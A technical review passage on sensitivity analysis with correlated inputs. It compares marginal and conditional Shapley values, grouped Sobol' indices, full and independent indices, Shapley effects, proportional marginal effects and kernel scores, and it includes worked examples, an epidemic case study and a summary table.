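Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, then reset up to ten of each applicant's inputs to the average, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used marginal values than when they used conditional ones. This supports the view that a refused applicant needs marginal values, but the result was nearly certain beforehand, because in a linear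 model the input with the largest marginal value is by definition the one whose resetting changes the prediction most.

In their second case, the goal was to discover which genes drive a drug response. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a linear model that keeps only a few inputs and tends to pick one from each correlated cluster, sometimes the wrong one. Using conditional Shapley values, which spread the credit over the cluster, they found more of the 40 genes than with marginal values. But with a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, marginal values gave about as good results as the conditional values had. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

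Sometimes the analyst wants an unused input to receive credit. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with the inputs in the model. A regulator could similarly use conditional values to find out whether a lending model that excludes ethnicity relies on stand-ins for it. Marginal values would be zero for ethnicity because the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues concede that simply checking the correlations could also reveal such stand-ins.

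Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, traces the disagreement to hidden assumptions about missing causal information, and concludes that the conditional approach is unsound and that analysts should prefer the marginal one. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes causal relevance from both association and usefulness for prediction. It defines an input as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Whether a real-world quantity is causally relevant is a third question, separate from those that conditional and marginal sampling address. Janzing and colleagues change only the model's input, but raising someone's actual income may also change her debts, and neither kind of sampling can show by how much.

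### Simulators that run anywhere

The case for marginal sampling is stronger for a simulator than for a trained model. A random forest has to extrapolate where it has no training data, but a simulator applies the same equations everywhere. In the curve-fitting example, the measurements rule out a steep line combined with a strong bend, yet the program can still calculate that curve. A developer who wants to know what the slope does in the code can therefore use the result.

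The developer should still not divide a change measured on unrelated combinations of inputs by the variance of the correlated runs, which is how the index of 5 arose. If the inputs of Y = X1 + X2 are treated as independent throughout, each has an index of 0.5. That value describes the formula correctly, but not the uncertainty the planners face.

The case for marginal sampling is weaker when it produces physically impossible inputs. Many models of river flow or crops include two properties of the soil, the water it holds after draining and the water left when plants wilt. The first must be larger than the second, but if their ranges overlap, marginal sampling will sometimes reverse them. The program may then crash or return a number that describes no possible soil. The equations were never meant for such inputs, so running them there adds no information. An analyst can measure how serious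 the problem is before running the model by counting the rows in the mixed tables where the two values are reversed.

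## Which methods are meant for correlated inputs, and what does each give up?

With independent inputs, the first-order index shows how useful it is to measure an input, and it is zero for any input the program doesn't use. With correlated inputs, no single index can do both. In the heating example, the thermometer in the next town is useful to a forecaster even though the program never reads it. Each of the following methods gives priority to one of these properties, reports both separately or compromises between them.

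### One index for the whole group

The simplest method, proposed by Jacques and co-workers, is to put correlated inputs into one group and measure the influence of the group instead of each input. This works because the Sobol' decomposition still holds for groups that are independent of one another. The analyst can use the standard algorithm, copying all the columns of a group from table B into table A together. Each group's values come from a single row, so no impossible combination arises. If four of a model's 19 inputs are correlated, the model has 16 groups, and with 1,000 rows per table the analysis takes 18,000 runs instead of 21,000. The analyst needs only a set of joint values for each group, such as rows of measurements, and no formula for their distribution.

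The group's index cannot show which input in the group matters. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* objects that the analyst may need the indices of individual inputs, for example because a laboratory can measure only one of them. Grouping also fails when correlation links every input, as it usually does after a model is fitted to data, because a single group containing all the inputs always accounts for 100 per cent of the variance.

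Portone and colleagues show that an analyst can still rank two groups of inputs that are correlated with each other, in their case the ordinary parameters of a model and the parameters that represent doubts about its equations. With only two groups, the total-order indices T and first-order indices S satisfy T1 = 1 − S2 and T2 = 1 − S1, so both indices rank the groups in the same order. With three groups, the two rankings can differ. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + X3, where every input has variance 1, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. The total-order indices are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.21, so X3 appears to matter most, although X1 and X2 together account for 79 per cent of the variance.

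### Drawing plausible replacements

Kucherenko and co-workers kept the definitions of S and T but changed the sampling. To estimate T for an input, the analyst fixes the other inputs in a sample row and redraws that input from its distribution given their values. To estimate S, the analyst fixes the input and redraws all the others given its value. When inputs are correlated, these estimates approach the correct values, while those from the standard algorithm do not.

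According to Hart and Gremaud, computing all the total-order indices takes N(k + 1) runs, about the same as for independent inputs. The difficulty is drawing each input from its distribution given the others. A simple formula gives that distribution for normal inputs, but for most other distributions the analyst has to estimate it.

Each index keeps its own meaning, but with correlated inputs the indices no longer add up to anything useful.

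Hart and Gremaud interpret T as the error of the best approximation that omits an input, and they use this to advise on simplifying models. An emulator trained on the remaining inputs cannot have an error smaller than T. Replacing the input with a function of the others is easier, and the error is then between T and 4T if the model behaves similarly at the new points and the original ones. They concede that this condition rarely holds and cannot be verified. As a rough check, they suggest recalculating T with slightly different input distributions, because a T that stays small is better evidence that the replacement is safe.

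### Indices with and without the correlation

Mara and Tarantola calculated separate indices for an input's influence with and without its correlations. In a later version, written with Annoni, each input gets four indices. The method relies on the *Rosenblatt transformation*, which turns correlated inputs into independent ones:

1. Put the inputs in some order.
2. Replace the first input's value with its rank in its own distribution, a number from 0 to 1.
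3. Replace the second input's value with its rank among the values that are plausible given the first input, the third's with its rank given the first two, and so on.

The ranks are independent and uniform, so the standard algorithm works on them. Before each run, the computer converts the ranks back into ordinary input values.

The meaning of an index depends on the input's place in the order. Indices for the first input include the effects of everything it shares with the others, and are called *full*. Those for the last input cover only the part of it that cannot be predicted from the others, and are called *independent*. The analyst repeats the calculation with k different orders, so that every input comes first once and last once. The full first-order index is the ordinary S, and the independent total-order index is the ordinary T.

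For the heating model, in which the program uses X1 and ignores X2, the four indices are:

| Input | Full first-order | Full total-order | Independent first-order | Independent total-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, used | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| X2, unused | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

X2 matters only through its correlation with X1, and the table shows this without anyone reading the code.

The two additional indices also help to separate correlation from interaction. In the sum Y = X1 + X2 with a correlation of −0.9, the gap between S and T comes entirely from correlation, though it looks like an interaction. For each input, the first-order and total-order full indices are both 0.05, and the first-order and total-order independent indices are both 0.95. Since the two indices in each pair are equal, there is no interaction.

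This separation is less clean when the dependence is more complicated, because the interactions are between the ranks and not between the original inputs. Suppose the spread of X2 grows with the size of X1. The effect of X2's rank on the output then depends on X1, so the method gives an interaction even if the program only adds the two inputs.

The transformation requires the distribution of each input conditional on those before it, for k different orderings of the inputs. Calculating all four indices this way takes about 4N model runs per input, or 76,000 for 19 inputs with N = 1,000, and produces 76 indices to interpret.

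### A decomposition with weaker rules

The generalised decomposition of Chastaing and colleagues requires each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms whose inputs are a subset of its own. If each term's share is its covariance with the output, as a fraction of the output's variance, the shares sum to 1 and an input that the program ignores gets zero. Their numerical method, in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013), builds the terms from simple functions and solves systems of linear equations to find the weights that make the terms meet the correlation requirement.

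The drawback is that a share can be negative. Suppose Y = X1 + X2, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of −0.9. The natural split into X1 and X2 gives them shares of −0.37 and 1.37. The negative share makes sense because X1 tends to cancel part of X2, which reduces the variance of the output from 9 to 4.6. But it is hard to use in a ranking because, as Owen and Prieur point out, an input that the program never uses has a share of 0 and would rank above X1.

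They also object that the theory excludes many practical cases, such as correlated normal inputs and pairs of inputs where one must always exceed the other.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, prove that the decomposition is unique if every input has a bounded range and the joint density stays between two positive limits for every combination of values in those ranges. They use it to explain image classifiers that first score a picture for concepts such as "beak" and then combine the scores. These scores are correlated, so the ordinary decomposition would not apply. They describe estimation as notoriously challenging and use a recent algorithm that decomposes a model made of many small decision trees. The user of a slow simulator could fit such a model to existing runs, but would then be explaining an emulator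 rather than the simulator itself.

### Sharing the variance equally

An input's Shapley effect is the share of the output variance that learning it removes, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be learned. Calculating it requires only the share that each group of inputs would remove if known, without splitting the model into terms. That share exists for any joint distribution, so Song, Nelson and Staum recommended Shapley effects for dependent inputs. The effects still sum to 1, and none is negative, because learning another input never raises the variance expected to remain.

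With two inputs, the Shapley effect is halfway between S and T. In the heating model, X1 gets 0.595 and the unused X2 gets 0.405. Herin, Il Idrissi and co-workers, whose alternative is described below, cite the name "Shapley's joke" for cases where an unused input gets a positive effect.

With more than two inputs, the Shapley effect need not lie between S and T, as it always does for independent inputs. Iooss and Prieur studied the model Y = X1 + X2·X3, in which X1 and X3 are correlated. If all three inputs are normal with variance 1 and the correlation is 0.7, then X3 has an S of 0.245, a T of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.29. The Shapley effect combines X3's interaction with X2 and its correlation with X1 in one number, so the two can't be separated. Monteiro and colleagues count this as a limitation, along with the credit that Shapley effects give to inputs the model doesn't use.

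Owen and Prieur defend equal credit with an extreme case. Suppose a program returns 1,000,000·X1 + X2, and X1 is always exactly 1,000,000 times X2. X1 has a far larger coefficient and spread, but the two inputs have equal Shapley effects. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because either input alone determines the output. They also show that converting an input to another scale, such as a logarithm, leaves its Shapley effect unchanged.

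The figure of 0.405 for X2 suits a report that has to divide the whole variance among all the inputs without counting any of it twice, and that accepts shares that come from correlation. It is of little use to someone who can read only one thermometer, because reading X2's would remove 81 per cent of the variance. It also doesn't help a programmer, who needs to know that X2 can be deleted.

According to *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, a Shapley effect close to zero is a good reason to fix an input, because it rules out a significant influence through either interaction or correlation. A large effect doesn't show that the input is needed. Shapley effects also avoid a problem with T, which can be close to zero for both of two correlated inputs even when the pair matters. At a correlation of 0.9, each input of the sum has a T of 0.05 but a Shapley effect of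 0.5.

The main obstacle is computation, because ten inputs form 1,023 groups and 19 inputs form 524,287. Song and colleagues therefore sampled random orders of the inputs and used only three model runs for each estimate of a remaining variance. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (Broto, Bachoc and Depecker, 2018) instead estimates each group's value once and reuses it for every input, which gives more accurate effects for the same number of runs. This method still needs an estimate for every group, so random orders are more practical with many inputs.

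Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 runs to estimate Shapley effects for the Ishigami function, which has just three inputs. They then replaced the function with a Gaussian process emulator. An emulator trained on 200 runs explained 98 per cent of the output's variance and gave satisfactory estimates. With 50 runs, it explained 78 per cent and the estimates were much worse.

### Sharing in proportion

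Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, changed the weights of the orders so that an unused input gets nothing. Their calculation starts with every input known and makes them unknown one at a time. It assigns each input the rise in expected remaining variance when that input becomes unknown.

In the heating model, the two inputs can become unknown in either order. If X2 becomes unknown first, the remaining variance stays at 0, then rises to 1 once X1 is also unknown. If X1 becomes unknown first, the remaining variance rises only to 0.19, because X2 still gives a good estimate of X1. It rises by the other 0.81 when X2 becomes unknown too. Shapley effects weight the two orders equally, so X2 gets the average of 0 and 0.81, which is 0.405.

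*Proportional marginal effects* (PME) weight each order by 1 divided by the product of the remaining variances after each step, so an order counts more if its remaining variance stays low. The order that starts with X2 has a remaining variance of 0 at one step, which would make its weight infinite. Herin and colleagues take the limit, in which this order gets all the weight, so X2 gets 0 and X1 gets 1.

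For any model with two inputs, the rule reduces to a simple formula:

PME of X1 = T1 / (T1 + T2)

PME are never negative and sum to 1. Herin and colleagues prove that an input's PME is zero exactly when the output can be computed without that input, provided no input is an exact function of the others.

The two rules also differ when the program uses every input. Take Y = X1 + 3·X2 + X3, where all the inputs are normal with variance 1, X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9, and X1 is independent. The formulas from Herin and colleagues give:

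| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| PME | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the Shapley effects of X2 and X3 become equal, while PME still divide their joint share nine to one, the ratio of the squared coefficients.

Proportional marginal effects (PME) are better for deciding which inputs a model needs, while Shapley effects are better for an account of uncertainty that includes indirect influence. Herin and colleagues recommend using both. If an input has a PME of zero and a clearly positive Shapley effect, the model doesn't use that input, but the input is correlated with one the model does use.

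PME give no credit to an input that is only correlated with one the model uses, such as the thermometer in the next town, so they are a poor guide to what to measure when the best input is expensive to measure. Like exact Shapley effects, they also require the remaining variance for every group of inputs. When inputs are strongly correlated, PME depend on ratios of very small numbers. For the sum of two inputs with equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, each T is 0.005, so an estimation error of a few thousandths could turn an equal division into a very unequal one.

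### Kernel scores

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether runs with similar inputs have similar outputs, does not require independent inputs. But it was hard to interpret, partly because adding an input to a group could lower the group's score. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, remove this problem by adjusting a standard kernel so that its functions average to zero over the input distribution, and then adding a constant. With such kernels, adding an input never lowers a group's score, so they can define first-order and total indices that lie between 0 and 1.

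The analogy with Sobol' indices fails for an input the model doesn't use. With the new kernels, a group's score is the sum of its members' own scores plus a joint part that is never negative. In the heating model, X2 has a positive score because it is correlated with the output, so adding it to X1 raises the score even though X2 provides no further information about the output. A total index based on this increase is positive for X2, whereas T is zero. Larsen and Alexanderian leave estimation for models with many inputs to future work.

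### An epidemic model fitted to data

Most of these methods need draws of some inputs given the others. When only a sample of input values is available, Broto and colleagues replace these draws with nearest neighbours from the sample. In their experiments, the estimated Shapley effects were about as accurate as with exact draws. A more common approach is to fit a *copula*, a formula that describes how inputs depend on one another separately from their individual distributions. The usual Gaussian copula assumes a symmetric dependence like that of correlated normal variables.

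Wang (2026), in *Bayesian-calibrated global sensitivity analysis for mathematical models using generative AI*, trained neural networks to produce the draws. One case study uses a simple model of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan with four uncertain inputs: the transmission rate, the diagnosis rate, the recovery rate and the initial number of infected people. The output is the total number of people infected.

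Wang used *Bayesian calibration* to fit the model to daily new confirmed cases from 21 January to 4 February 2020. This method starts from a plausible distribution for the inputs and gives more weight to sets of values that reproduce the data well. It produced 10,000 sets of values in which the inputs were correlated. Correlation is expected because two weeks of case numbers mainly reflect how fast an epidemic grows, and a high transmission rate with fast diagnosis can produce the same growth as a lower rate with slower diagnosis.

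Four small neural networks, each trained on 6,000 of these sets, learned the Rosenblatt transformation for one order of the inputs. They reproduced the fitted distributions well except in the long tail of the initial number of infected people. Wang then estimated the full and independent indices with N = 2,000 and computed the margins of error from 2,000 bootstrap resamples.

The transmission rate had the most influence on the size of the outbreak, followed by the diagnosis rate. Both passed the usual threshold of 0.1, and the other two inputs mattered less. The transmission rate's full total-order index was much larger than its full first-order index, which suggests that it interacted with other inputs. The diagnosis rate's full indices were larger than its independent ones, so it shared part of its influence with other inputs.

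The comparison between full and independent indices needs some caution, because Wang appears to confuse the two in a test on the sum of three correlated inputs. Wang lists 0.29 as the exact full total-order index of the third input, but 0.29 is the independent total-order index and the full one is 0.84. The ranking of the four epidemic inputs is probably more reliable than the contrast between the two kinds of index.

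Ignoring the correlation would have distorted the forecast itself. When Wang swapped the transmission rates between two sets of fitted values, as the standard algorithm does, the predicted numbers of infected people became much more spread out than the data allowed. Such inflation can push indices above 1. Wang doesn't publish the standard algorithm's indices for the epidemic, but a test with the Ishigami function and strongly dependent inputs shows how large the error can be:

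| Method | T of X1 | T of X2 | T of X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Network used for the epidemic model | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Diffusion model | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The standard algorithm ranked the most important input last. A *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, came closest. But it draws some inputs given the others using a heuristic that does not guarantee the exact conditional distribution.

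Wang concludes that lockdowns and other measures to reduce transmission are among the most effective ways to limit infections, and that more testing would also help. The indices are weak evidence for this because they show which uncertainties in the fitted inputs go with uncertainty about the outbreak's size. A lockdown changes the transmission rate but not the diagnosis rate, so the correlation in the fitted values no longer holds. To estimate a lockdown's effect, an analyst should run the model with a lower transmission rate.

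Wang also used the diffusion model to estimate Shapley effects for a 13-input model of a cancer therapy, fitted to one patient's data. Four inputs that together determine how fast the therapeutic cells multiply had effects totalling 16.7 per cent of the variance of the peak cell count. The calculation used 100,000 random orderings of the inputs, which takes about 3.6 million model runs. That is feasible for a model made of a few differential equations, but not for a simulator that takes a minute per run.

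### The methods compared

In the table, k is the number of inputs and N is the number of rows per table. An unused input is one that the program does not use but that is correlated with an input it does use.

| Method | Sums to 1? | Credit to an unused input? | What the analyst must know about the joint distribution | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One index per correlated group | Yes, with interactions between groups | Hidden within the group | Which inputs are correlated, and joint values for each group | Lowest: N runs per group, plus 2N |
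| S and T with conditional sampling | No | S yes, T no | Distribution of inputs given others | Low: about N(k + 1) runs for all T |
| Full and independent indices | No | Full yes, independent no | Conditional distributions in k orders | Moderate: about 4N runs per input |
| Generalised decomposition | Yes, but shares can be negative | No | A sample, and no impossible combinations | Moderate: one set of runs, but difficult fitting |
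| Shapley effects | Yes | Yes | Conditional distributions for many groups, or a large sample | High: up to 2^k − 1 groups, or many random orders |
| Proportional marginal effects | Yes | No | Conditional distributions for all groups | High: 2^k − 1 groups |
| Kernel indices | No | Yes | A sample of inputs and outputs | Low: existing runs, but untested with many inputs |
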